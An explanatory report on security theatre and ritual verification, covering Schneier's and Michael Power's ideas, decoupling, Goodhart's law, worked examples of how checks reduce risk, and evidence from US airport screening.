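# Security theatre and ritual verification: when more checking does not improve safety

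## What security theatre and ritual verification mean

Security theatre and ritual verification are two names for checking that reassures people far more than it protects them. One example is the photo ID check in an office lobby. Nearly every adult carries identification, so the guard lets in nearly everyone, including a thief with a genuine driving licence. The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses this example in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) and says no one has ever explained what protection the check gives.

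*Security theatre* is a measure that makes people feel more secure with little or no effect on the actual risk. Barry Popik's online entry *Security Theater* traces the phrase to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003). Schneier's definition has since shifted from purpose to effect. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), which defends some theatre for calming people who feel less safe than they are, describes it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". By 2009 his definition covers measures that reassure the public "without doing anything to actually improve their security". Effect is the better test because an outsider can measure it but can usually only guess at a purpose.

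*Ritual verification* is checking that mainly produces reassurance and legitimacy and has little effect on the thing being checked. The idea comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999, first published in 1997) links the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. In this report, a *check* is any test, inspection, audit, evaluation or certification that compares something with a standard.

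Suppose the office building's insurer sends an auditor, who confirms that the guard asked every visitor for ID and logged each name. The ID desk is security theatre, and the audit of it is ritual verification. The auditor's report is accurate and gives the insurer a document for its files, but the laptops are no safer. The *underlying performance* is the outcome that a check is meant to improve, as distinct from the records about it. In this example, it is the number of thefts.

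### Fraud, honest failure, capture and Goodhart's law

Neither security theatre nor ritual verification implies that anyone means to deceive. Fraud involves that intent, as when an inspector certifies a site without visiting it or a manager forges training records. A lobby guard and the building's owner may both believe that the guard's work improves security.

Research on corporate social responsibility, where many firms adopt policies that they do not carry out, offers some direct evidence on intent. Organisation theorists call this separation between formal procedures and actual work *decoupling*. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) compared 17 multinational firms in seven industries, using 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions. The firms were matched in groups of two or three, each with at least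 one firm that put its policies into practice and one that largely did not. Where outsiders could not see into a firm, managers who decoupled did so on purpose. Where outsiders made incompatible demands, the result depended on how far managers agreed about the situation, and a gap between policy and practice could open without anyone having chosen it. Because the sample was small and picked for contrast, the study cannot show how common each pattern is, but it does show that decoupling can be unintentional.

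Sometimes all the participants also see through the exercise. In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (2000) wrote that audits of British universities seem to test how well academics perform, but "everyone knows" that they test how amenable academics are to being audited. Such an audit can continue to make a university look legitimate to outsiders without anyone lying.

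An honest measure that doesn't work is harder to distinguish from a ritual. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. A hospital whose staff sign the hand-washing sheet without washing has a gap between policy and practice. If they all wash, but with a soap that doesn't work against the infection going round, the gap is between means and ends. Bromley and Powell think that means–ends gaps have become the more common and more serious problem, and that organisations facing them often divert resources from their core goals to monitoring and evaluation.

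The hospital with the useless soap has made a mistake, and if it tracks infections it will notice and buy a different soap. The washing gradually becomes a ritual when the hospital treats the signed sheets as proof of hygiene, regardless of infection rates. The distinction is a matter of degree, and if theatre is defined by its effect, some honest failures are theatre too. A useful test is how much of a measure's value to its sponsor would remain if it were shown not to work. The soap would lose almost all of its value, while the ID desk may keep most of it.

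*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. This does not settle whether the regulator's checks work. A captured regulator may run empty inspections, or strict ones that keep newcomers out of the market. Pointless checks can also appear where no regulator is involved, such as an ID desk in a building's lobby.

Goodhart's law comes closer. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Strathern later gave the point its familiar general form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The paper applies this to benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. A benchmark score tracks a model's ability until developers train on data that includes the test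 items, report results selectively or tune the model to its raters' preferences, after which the score increasingly reflects the tuning.

The damage from optimising a measure depends on how the measure differs from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model this discrepancy mathematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They construct a case in which the goal seldom takes extreme values but the discrepancy has a "heavy tail", meaning that very large discrepancies are not so rare. In that case, optimising the measure hard leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after higher scores have stopped serving the goal.

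Goodhart's law describes a measure that was informative but stopped being so once people started targeting it. Some rituals begin as measures of this kind. The ID check at the desk was never informative, because holding a driving licence had no bearing on whether a visitor was a thief.

### The parts of a check

Every check has a standard, evidence about the thing being examined, a checker who compares the evidence with the standard, an audience that relies on the result, and a consequence. In the lobby, the standard is having a photo ID, the evidence is the card, the checker is the guard, the audience is the tenants, and the consequence of failing is being refused entry. Most of these parts work, since the guard does look for a card and turn away people without one, but the standard is faulty.

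Standards often go wrong by drifting towards whatever is easy to count. A summary of Power's research, written for the REF (the UK's national assessment of university research), gives the example of value-for-money audits in the public sector. These were supposed to examine outcomes and the effectiveness of policy, but tended to examine measurable outputs and cost-efficiency.

Other checks rely on weak evidence. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), a paper on reviewing scientific work, draws on both traditions when it warns of "verification theater" and cites Power. It contrasts a test that runs software and produces logs with a checklist on which authors write a paragraph of justification. Authors can write that paragraph well even if the software is bad. Evidence also goes out of date, so the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal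 for outside audits of leading AI companies, includes a "validity period", after which readers should stop relying on a finding or revisit it because the system may have changed.

That glossary defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The definition is sensible, and the insurer's auditor in the lobby fully met it by confirming that the guard asks for ID. Whether verification protects anyone depends on which claim the checker chooses to verify and on what people do with the answer.

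### How a check can lower risk

A check lowers risk in two main ways. Inspectors can find faults that somebody then corrects, or people may prevent faults because they expect an inspection.

Finding faults requires a check that separates safe sites from unsafe ones, and a high pass rate reveals little about whether it does. Take an invented example. One site in ten is unsafe, and 98% of safe sites pass. Under a weak check 90% of the unsafe sites pass as well. Under a strong check only 20% of them do. If *u* is the share of sites that are unsafe, *m* the share of unsafe sites that pass and *s* the share of safe sites that pass, then the chance that a site with a pass is unsafe is

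$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{u\,m}{u\,m+(1-u)\,s}$$

For the weak check this comes to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.882), or about 9.3%. The chance was 10% before the inspection, so the tenant, buyer or worker learns almost nothing from the pass. For the strong check it comes to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.882), or about 2.2%. The table gives the same figures as counts for 1,000 sites. Its last column adds a strong check in a safer industry, where one site in a hundred is unsafe.

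| | Weak check, 10% unsafe | Strong check, 10% unsafe | Strong check, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sites that pass | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Safe sites that pass | 882 of 900 | 882 of 900 | 970 of 990 |
| Total passes | 972 | 902 | 972 |
| Chance that a site with a pass is unsafe | 9.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

However, finding an unsafe site does not make it safe. In a second invented example, 10 of 100 sites are unsafe. Inspectors find 8 of the 10, but only one owner makes the repair, so 9 sites remain unsafe. In general, if inspectors find a share *d* of the unsafe sites and owners repair a share *r* of those, the number of unsafe sites falls by the fraction *d* × *r*, here 0.8 × 0.125, or 10%. Better inspectors would hardly help. If they found all 10 unsafe sites and owners still repaired only one in eight, an average of 8.75 would remain. If inspectors still found only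 8 but owners repaired them all, 2 would remain.

An owner tempted to skip maintenance weighs the money saved against the chance of being caught and the consequences. In the second example, the owner of an unsafe site faces an 80% chance that inspectors will find the fault but only a 10% chance of having to repair it. An owner who knows this has little reason to act early. A credible consequence therefore both corrects the faults that inspectors find and deters new ones. Power accepts the need for audits, although many readers associate him with hostility to them. He argued in The Independent in the 1990s that without strict external oversight, the public sector and business tend strongly towards fraud and waste.

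A check deters people through their beliefs about it, which can be false. Shops sell dummy security cameras, some of them empty housings with a flashing light, to customers who hope burglars will mistake them for real ones. If burglars do stay away, the dummy has lowered the risk of burglary and is not pure theatre, although it records nothing. The guard in the lobby may also put off an occasional thief. A critic who calls a measure theatre therefore has to show both that it detects little and that it deters few people.

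### What can show that a check works

Organisations that run checks tend to report how many they carried out, how many sites passed and how many faults they found. None of these counts alone can show whether underlying performance improved. The number of audits measures effort. The number of passes is ambiguous because, as the table shows, 972 passes out of 1,000 can come from a check that misses nearly all faults in a dangerous industry or from one that catches most faults in a safe industry. A site that passes is much more likely to be safe in the second case.

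The number of findings is not a reliable measure of safety either. The inspectors in the second example would report eight findings whether owners repaired one site or all eight. If the count fell to four the next year, half the faults may have been fixed, or the inspectors may have searched less thoroughly. A check would produce no findings if it deterred every fault or if it could not detect any.

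Better evidence has to come from outside the check's own records. The most direct kind is *outcome data*, such as thefts, injuries or measured emissions, which work well when the bad event is common. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, points out that crime rates will fairly soon show if a burglar alarm is useless, but when there are no attacks before or after a new antiterrorism system is introduced, people can only guess whether it works.

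When the events a check guards against are rare, it can be evaluated with a *covert test*, an unannounced trial such as carrying a dummy weapon through a checkpoint. The test measures how often the checkers detect what they should. Because the testers know what they planted, they can count the misses, which ordinary records never contain. A small number of trials leaves considerable uncertainty. A checkpoint that catches 20 dummies out of 20 could still have a miss rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A covert test also does not measure whether anybody corrects the faults that checkers find in ordinary work, or how many people the check deters.

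A *backcheck* tests whether an auditor's measurements are accurate. A second party repeats the measurement before the site has had time to change and compares the two readings. If the auditor's readings are consistently more favourable, something is wrong with the auditor or the method. Matching readings show that the report was accurate, but people may still not act on it.

To tell whether the check as a whole changed anything, an investigator needs a *comparison group* of similar sites with no check or a different version of it. Comparing the same sites before and after can be badly misleading, because regulators often send inspectors after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be more ordinary whether or not anyone inspects. The best method is to assign sites to the check at random and compare outcomes, which measures the combined effect of deterrence and correction.

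The theory of ritual verification needs to be tested by comparison, as do the checks it criticises. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power notes that critics of the original book found, among other weaknesses, a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to choose cases by their result. Someone who studies only audits that went wrong cannot tell which features caused the harm, because audits that went well may have had the same ones.

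## Michael Power's explanation of the growth of auditing

Power, who teaches at the London School of Economics (LSE), first made his case in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and expanded it in *The Audit Society* (1997). Accountants had audited company accounts for generations, but from the early 1980s British hospitals, schools and universities also faced audits of their medical care, teaching or value for money. Power wanted to explain why auditing had spread, and why audits that disappointed people so often led to more auditing. He covered much of the same ground in a 1994 book chapter, also called *The Audit Society*. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, quotes the chapter's main claims to attack them.

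### Three pressures for more auditing

One pressure behind the growth of auditing was *new public management*, the effort to run public services more like businesses. Ministers gave hospitals and schools their own budgets and let managers decide how to spend them, but still had to answer to parliament for the results. Auditing seemed to let ministers delegate spending decisions and still account for the results. In a 1994 chapter quoted by Maltby, Power calls auditing "the shadow of hierarchy", because it preserves the appearance of central control after the centre has stopped giving direct orders.

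Another cause was a growing demand for accountability. Taxpayers, patients and parents wanted evidence that services used money well, and company auditing offered a ready-made model. Shareholders cannot watch the managers who run their company, so they rely on an outsider to confirm the accounts. Power argues that governments that adopt this model also adopt a distrust of the people doing the work. According to *In checking, we trust*, Bogdanor's review of the book, Power concluded that the growth of auditing was unlikely to increase transparency or democracy, and that a managerial concern with value for money was supplementing or even displacing accountability to voters.

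The remaining pressure came from quality assurance, methods that manufacturers had developed to keep their products consistent. A regulator with a few dozen inspectors cannot watch every factory or bank, but it can require each firm to have its own controls and then check that they exist. The REF summary of Power's research describes a shift from direct to indirect government, through regulators and organisations' own systems of self-control.

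### Auditing the controls instead of the work

A quality assurance system works as a loop. An organisation sets objectives and measures its performance against them. Managers monitor the measurements and use them to correct the work or revise the objectives. For example, a bakery that wants no metal in its bread might install a detector on the production line to reject contaminated loaves. A supervisor logs the rejects, the manager reviews the log every week, and engineers repair any machine that is shedding metal.

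In the kind of audit that Power describes, an auditor at a bakery confirms that it has a written objective, that its log is complete, that the manager signed each weekly review and that every problem has a repair record. Power calls this the *control of control*, because the auditor checks the bakery's own checking system rather than the bread itself.

This approach has advantages, because the detector runs on every shift, whereas an auditor who cuts open fifty loaves learns only about those fifty. But the auditor's conclusion depends on how well the records reflect what is in the bread. If someone has set the detector to ignore small fragments, the log, signatures and repair records can all be in order while customers find metal in their bread.

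The bakery also largely chooses its own objectives. International standards for quality management, such as ISO 9001, require a firm to set objectives and follow procedures, but leave the level of quality largely to the firm and its customers. A firm can therefore earn a certificate by consistently making a mediocre product. Maltby objects that British standards also help to distinguish safe electrical goods from ones that electrocute people. She is right about product standards, because a laboratory tests the appliance itself. Power's argument applies only where auditors check just the management system.

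Control of control needs records, but much good work leaves none. A university tutor who spends half an hour persuading a struggling student not to drop out gives an auditor nothing to examine unless the tutor also fills in a form. *Auditability* is the extent to which an auditor can check an activity. Power argues that organisations have to create auditability by setting up committees, forms and indicators. Auditing then helps to determine what counts as performance. For example, a university that audits tutoring through the forms may start to treat the number of recorded meetings as the measure of its quality.

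### Comfort, disappointment and further audits

People often expect more from an audit than auditors promise. Investors may assume that a clean report rules out fraud or imminent collapse, when the auditors have only given an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Accountants call this difference the *expectation gap* and usually regard it as a problem for their profession. Power argued in a 1994 chapter that the gap benefits both auditors and regulators. Auditors "can help themselves to the high fees that correspond to high expectations", and regulators appear to have more assurance than the audit provides. Maltby replied that Power had left out the investors, employees and creditors who would gain from an audit that worked. Her reply shows that the gap harms these groups, but they have little say over how auditors work, so it can persist anyway.

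Auditors also face institutional pressure to reassure. A critical report on a bank may frighten its depositors, and a critical report on a hospital embarrasses the ministry that funds it. Auditors make many judgements on uncertain evidence, and most of the people they deal with prefer a favourable answer. Some auditors still report serious problems. Maltby cites a 1997 report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young, paid by the company it was auditing, disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam.

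Auditing shifts trust from the people doing the work to the auditors, who then need auditors of their own. When an audit misses a scandal, people ask who was checking the auditors. After accounting frauds at the American companies Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess their company's financial controls and outside auditors to report on them. It also created a board, overseen by the stock market regulator, to inspect the auditors. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, notes that firms and their advisers then documented their controls in far more detail than the formal rules required.

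Another layer of checking can help if it adds new evidence, as a backcheck does. If the checkers at each layer only read the files from the layer below, an error at the bottom can pass to the top.

### Decoupling and the appearance of order

The idea of decoupling comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they asked why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work didn't follow them. The usual explanation was that these formal structures coordinate work efficiently, but Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt them to look legitimate. A safety department makes a company look responsible rather than negligent to insurers and courts, whatever the department does. Economic analyses can reassure investors in the same way, although "no one may read, understand,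 or believe them".

Structures chosen for their appearance often get in the way of the work. A government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom, and rules from different authorities may conflict. A school would teach badly if it enforced every rule, but it would lose support if it openly rejected them. It can avoid both problems by decoupling, which means keeping the official structure, leaving teachers to do what works, and not collecting data that would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and that confidence may even encourage people to work harder at solving problems informally. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall.

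Meyer and Rowan propose, as a claim to be tested, that organisations that depend on legitimacy will try to minimise inspection, because inspectors may find the gap between formal structure and actual practice and because inspection implies distrust. They add that funders and accrediting agencies also prefer not to look closely. This is awkward for Power, because it implies that auditing should have stayed rare in schools, hospitals and universities, where he says it exploded.

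Power's idea of "control of control" partly resolves the conflict. An auditor who checks committees and records is inspecting the formal structure and may never examine the work itself, so the organisation can welcome the audit as further proof of its legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan partly anticipated this, since they expected such organisations both to avoid inspection and to turn it into a ceremony.

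### Colonisation and British research assessment

Audits can also have the opposite effect, which Power calls *colonisation*, where the audit's measures and priorities reshape the work. For example, from 1986, panels of academics graded the research of British university departments every few years, and funding bodies used the grades to share out money. In a decoupled department, an administrator would write an impressive submission while the researchers carried on as before. In a colonised one, a historian might drop a ten-year project for a series of articles that would be ready before the deadline.

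The paperwork takes time from both kinds of department and from the assessors. In an article for *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, Power mentioned his LSE colleague Paul Preston, who was due to spend the summer of 1996 reading assessment documents instead of doing research.

Later rounds also graded *impact*, the effect of research outside universities. Power illustrates the colonisation of one person by this measure with a story he calls "stylized but not entirely fictional". A chief executive emails a researcher to say that her work helped him improve his company's management. She is pleased, but does nothing with the email. Then her university has to report its impact, and her dean urges her to build a case study around the message. She thinks the exercise is crude, but the case study earns the top score, the dean congratulates her and colleagues begin to ask her for advice. By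 the end she is seeking such emails. The first email was a by-product of useful research, but she collects the later ones for the assessment, so their number could rise without her research becoming any more useful.

LSE's REF impact case study of Power's research quotes a director at the National Audit Office, which audits British central government. The director says that ideas from *The Audit Society* shaped the office's discussions with the Treasury.

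Colonisation is sometimes desirable. Power's example is the checklist that pilots complete before take-off. Ticking a box is part of checking the aircraft and leaves a record for an auditor. Pilots accept these checklists because pilots normally design them and they fit how crews already work. Measurement can also draw attention to something an organisation values but has neglected, such as diversity. The harm colonisation does depends on what the measure leaves out and how much the organisation gives up to improve its score.

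### What the critics dispute

Several critics objected to Power's use of the word *audit*. He applied it to subjects as varied as company accounts, medical care and intellectual property, and wrote in the 1994 chapter that what these practices "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. Maltby mocks this breadth by adding two examples to the list: a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles and a Scottish project in which schoolchildren audit their own snacks. In *Debating the 'Power' of Audit* (2000), Christopher Humphrey and David Owen also found his use of the term too loose.

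Power's defence works if he is arguing that governments used the idea of auditing to make their programmes look well controlled, because loose use of the word "audit" is then part of the evidence. The defence fails when he makes claims about the effects of auditing. Surgeons who review deaths with colleagues may influence the work quite differently from accountants who check invoices, so we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

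In a paper also published in 2000, Mary Bowerman, Helen Raby and Humphrey looked for the audit society in British health care, policing and schools. They found plenty of performance measurement, but many of the measures were not audited. Unaudited measures can do a different kind of harm, which does not depend on any ritual of verification. For example, a police force may neglect serious crimes to meet a target for solving minor ones, which is an instance of Goodhart's law.

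Maltby also challenges Power's history. Power treats company auditing as the model that spread to the public sector, but the English Exchequer, the medieval royal treasury, was already auditing accounts in the twelfth century. In the industrial towns of the nineteenth century, auditors elected by ratepayers, government-appointed auditors and professional accountants competed to audit the new municipal corporations. By 1974, when those corporations disappeared, professional accountants audited only about two-thirds of them. Company auditors did not always stand between distrustful owners and managers either. In the mid-nineteenth century, cotton companies in Oldham used ordinary shareholders as amateur auditors and published the accounts in local newspapers. This evidence undermines Power's account of where public auditing came from, but it does not show whether auditing grew unusually fast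 after 1980.

Maltby reports that Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004) studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined. They called the audit explosion thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", a fault that Power acknowledges in his retrospective. Their result is strong evidence against a worldwide audit explosion, but one could still have occurred in Britain.

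Maltby ends by questioning the motives of the academics, doctors and civil servants who complain, describing their protests as "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". She may be right about some of them, but people with a selfish reason to complain can still be right about an audit's effects. Power himself did not ask for less accountability. In The Independent, on the day his pamphlet appeared, he called for more local, public and face-to-face forms of it to balance formal audits.

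### Power's replies and his later model

Power answered his early critics in *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000), where he accepted that auditing can sometimes restore trust. Donors who abandon a charity after a theft, for example, may return once an outside accountant has examined the books. With this concession, his theory no longer implies that auditing always breeds suspicion, and researchers can ask when it does.

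Maltby reports that Power, in *Evaluating the Audit Explosion* (2003), found growing evidence of harm but admitted that it was incomplete. She also quotes his view that researchers should focus on "evidence of negative consequences". Research designed that way would have the selection fault that Hood and colleagues describe.

In his 2019 paper, which the *Academy of Management Review* printed in 2021, Power tries to explain why people who dislike audits keep producing the records that audits need. He starts with the *audit trail*, the documents that let an auditor trace a published figure back to the events behind it. Staff first turn an event into a simple, standard record, such as a receipt or a questionnaire score. The organisation then combines these records into overall figures, and sometimes rankings. Power argues that repeating this process gradually changes the staff.

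Two forces act on staff. "Push" is their resistance to records that reduce complicated work to something crude. "Pull" is the attraction of seeing their performance in a form that they and others accept as fact. At first, push dominates. Staff comply only because they must, and they may keep the records separate from their actual work. As the records become routine, critics stop rejecting them and start to suggest better ones. Eventually staff take the figures for granted and introduce similar records elsewhere without being told to. Power invites academic readers to consider how much they enjoy being cited, despite their doubts about citation counts.

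If he is right, the model explains why auditing spread through organisations that, according to Meyer and Rowan, should have avoided inspection. Their staff learned to want the records. The model also predicts where this will happen fastest:

- Staff will resist less when new records fit their existing work. They will also resist less if they already rate restaurants or track their own health outside work.
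- Staff who fear blame will keep more detailed records than the rules require.
- Record-keeping will spread faster where the specialists who run it have power inside the organisation. A bank's risk managers may have such power, while a diversity officer who runs one half-day course a year may not.

*Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) describes how the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring, which connects with the habit of monitoring outside work.

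In his 2024 retrospective, Power presents the model as an answer to three criticisms of the book: its focus on Britain, its selection of cases and its lack of a mechanism. The model supplies a mechanism but does little to address the other two criticisms. Its main example is another British university, and Power wrote it to illustrate the stages, so it cannot test them.

### Which claims could evidence refute?

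Decoupling and colonisation together could make the theory too flexible. A supporter can call the result decoupling if an audit leaves the work unchanged, and colonisation if the work changes. A pessimistic reading of Power would be weakened if the work changed and underlying performance improved. Power accepts that this can happen, so the remaining dispute is about how often it does and under which conditions.

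Several of his claims are specific enough to test.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Auditing has grown sharply since the early 1980s | Flat or falling numbers of audits or auditors, under one consistent definition |
| Auditors now examine control systems more and the work itself less | Audit files in which direct tests of the work take up as large a share as before |
| Many audits reassure people without improving performance | Better outcomes at most audited sites than at similar sites without audits |
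| Audit measures reshape the work | Staff who divide their time and choose their tasks as they did before the audit |
| Staff eventually keep audit records without outside pressure | Records that lapse soon after the requirement ends |

To test the last claim, researchers need to specify in advance how much exposure to the records should be enough to overcome resistance. Power allows that the process can stall when staff keep the records only occasionally or when the records clash with established ways of working, so without a specified amount, researchers can always say that staff who still resist have not had enough exposure.

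Other claims are harder to test. The 1994 chapter says that "the audit society is the anxious society", but a demand for audits cannot be both the evidence of anxiety and what anxiety explains. Testing the claim would require a separate measure of anxiety.

The same chapter made the bolder claim that a reduction in the intensity of auditing was "literally unthinkable", which events have since contradicted. In 2010 the British government announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils, and ended the Commission's assessments of how well local services performed. The Commission closed in 2015. Private firms continued to audit the councils' accounts, so only part of the checking disappeared. Researchers can also use cuts like this one to test the audit trail model, by seeing whether councils go on collecting figures that nobody now requires.

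## Airport screening in the United States

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with four airliners. The agency oversees the screening of passengers and baggage at about 440 commercial airports. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, a Newsweek article for the TSA's 25th anniversary, Rahmanan (2026) reports that Schneier says he invented the term *security theatre* specifically to describe the agency. But airport security includes different measures, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

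### Feeling secure and being secure

Schneier distinguishes the reality of security from the feeling of it. The reality depends on how likely each danger is and how well the countermeasures work, while the feeling depends on how people react to both. In his 2008 essay, he writes that people mostly choose security by feeling. This usually serves them well, because feeling and reality tend to match when people have many cases to learn from and aren't too emotional about the subject. The two are less likely to match for terrorism, which is rare and provokes strong emotion.

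A government can calm a frightened public without reducing the danger, by taking visible measures that people believe will work. Such measures are often quicker than reducing the danger, which people may not notice, and they protect officials from blame for having done nothing. After the 2001 attacks, for example, National Guard soldiers stood in American airports with unloaded guns and no training that would have made them useful at a checkpoint.

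Schneier thinks that posting the soldiers was probably right anyway, because people were more afraid of flying than they needed to be. In 2007 he defended some security theatre, using as his main example a maternity ward where staff put a radio tag on each baby's ankle that set off an alarm if the baby passed through the doors. Schneier counted about 233 abductions of infants in the United States over 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, whereas about one baby in 145 died in infancy. The tags could therefore prevent very little harm, but they were cheap and helped parents relax when doctors took the baby away for tests.

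Unlike the ID check in the office lobby, which does not separate thieves from visitors, the tags may well stop an abductor. They count as theatre only because the risk was already so small. Schneier credits hospital education programmes with most of a steep fall in abductions but gives no figure for how many the tags prevented.

Schneier's defence of security theatre applies only when theatre raises the feeling of security to match the reality and no higher. A measure that meets this condition can later stop meeting it. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, describes a talk at which an audience member pointed out that if the threat grows, people will feel as safe as before and underestimate the danger. Schneier thinks that theatre usually costs more than it is worth.

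Reassurance at airports could save lives, because people who are afraid to fly may drive instead, which is much more dangerous over the same distance. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared American road traffic in the months after September 2001 with earlier years and found more driving and more fatal crashes. If the soldiers stationed at airports persuaded some of those drivers to fly, they may have prevented deaths even though they had no bullets.

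But security makes flying slower and more unpleasant, which can also push people onto the roads. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon found that passenger numbers fell when airports began to screen all checked baggage, and estimated that the switch to driving caused additional road deaths. They inferred those deaths from the drop in passengers, so the estimate depends on how many of those travellers drove instead of staying at home. A visible measure could raise or lower road deaths, depending on whether it reassures more travellers than it puts off.

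### Covert tests of the checkpoints

In June 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015), but the department classified the official results.

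Seventy attempts is a fairly small sample. If they were representative, the true detection rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 12%, and even 12% would be poor.

A more serious objection, that testers know things terrorists don't, doesn't apply to the 2015 tests. John Pistole, then the head of the TSA, had raised it in 2013, when he told Congress that the agency's testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screening procedures were. But Roth, the department's inspector general, told senators that auditors "without any special knowledge or training" had carried out the 2015 tests. Roth (2015) testified in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that the tests covered eight airports, although the press had reported dozens. The airports varied in size, and some used private screeners, but the results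 were consistent across all of them. Equipment, procedures and people had all failed. Roth also said that the TSA's internal tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

The TSA's new head, Peter Neffenger, blamed the failures on "a disproportionate focus on speed and efficiency" (The Washington Times, 2015) and retrained screeners on the weaknesses that the tests had exposed. The inspector general's testers returned in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) relied on one source, who said that checkpoints failed more than half the time and, when asked if the rate was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source called this an improvement. It may have been, but the public cannot tell whether the testers carried the same items or hid them equally well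 in both years. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) later told Congress that covert tests were still revealing "persistent and troubling problems".

The TSA also tests itself thousands of times a year. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed about 15,600 of these tests. Around 80 local teams tested screeners at their own airports, and teams from headquarters then repeated some of the same scenarios, which provided a check on the local results. In three successive six-month periods, the visiting teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams did, and the difference exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the difference was within that limit.

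GAO staff watched some of the tests and saw how screeners might have known a test was coming. At one airport, the official in charge of the local test stood at the checkpoint while it took place. At another, a screener said that the testers used the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched, but failed many of the headquarters tests. The TSA nevertheless used the local results in its quarterly performance reports to the White House budget office. Producing those figures didn't require anyone to lie, but they reassured officials in Washington more than the screeners' performance justified. The TSA later agreed to develop new measures.

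The headquarters inspectors ran separate tests, which GAO considered sound. From 2015 they submitted nine weaknesses to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. By September 2018, none had been formally resolved, and in some cases the TSA had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary called covert testing "pointless" if nobody has to reduce the weaknesses it uncovers. That is slightly too harsh, because a weakness can be reduced before it is formally resolved, and the 2015 tests did lead to retraining.

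### Watching passengers for signs of deception

The TSA also trained officers to look for passengers who seemed stressed, afraid or deceptive, and to refer them for extra screening. In principle, an officer could spot an attacker this way whatever weapon he carried. The programme, SPOT, had more than 2,800 employees, and Roth put its cost from 2007 to 2012 at about $878 million.

Roth, who doubted the programme worked, gave two examples of what its supporters hoped for. In 1999 a customs officer thought a driver named Ahmed Ressam was acting oddly, had his car searched and found explosives meant for an attack on Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer refused entry to Mohammed al Qahtani after hearing his evasive answers. Investigators later concluded that al Qahtani was meant to be the twentieth hijacker in the September 11 attacks. These were real successes, but they don't provide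 a detection rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous people other officers let through. The second officer was also questioning al Qahtani, which may reveal more than watching a queue.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) cited four reviews, covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, which found that people who judge deception from behaviour do no better than chance, or only slightly better. GAO also found flaws in the Department of Homeland Security's own validation study. Officers referred passengers at different rates, which raised doubts about whether they were all looking for the same signs. The department disputed the analysis, but GAO stood by its advice to limit funding for behaviour detection. In 2017 GAO examined a revised list of behaviours and found no valid evidence for most of them.

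People in laboratory experiments usually lie with little at stake, so the experiments can't rule out that a suicide bomber would be visibly terrified. But even very good observers would mostly pick out innocent people. American airports screened about 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015. If officers could spot 90% of attackers and wrongly picked out only 1% of everyone else, which is far better than the research suggests, they would still pick out about 18,000 innocent people on a day with one attacker. That might be tolerable if the extra search reliably found weapons, but the tester with the fake bomb on his back got through a pat-down.

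### Cockpit doors and the cost of each layer

According to Schneier, the most important improvements since 2001 were reinforcing the cockpit door and teaching passengers to fight back. The September 11 hijackers took over the controls so that they could crash the planes into their targets. A locked, reinforced door makes taking over the controls much harder, even if a screener has missed a weapon.

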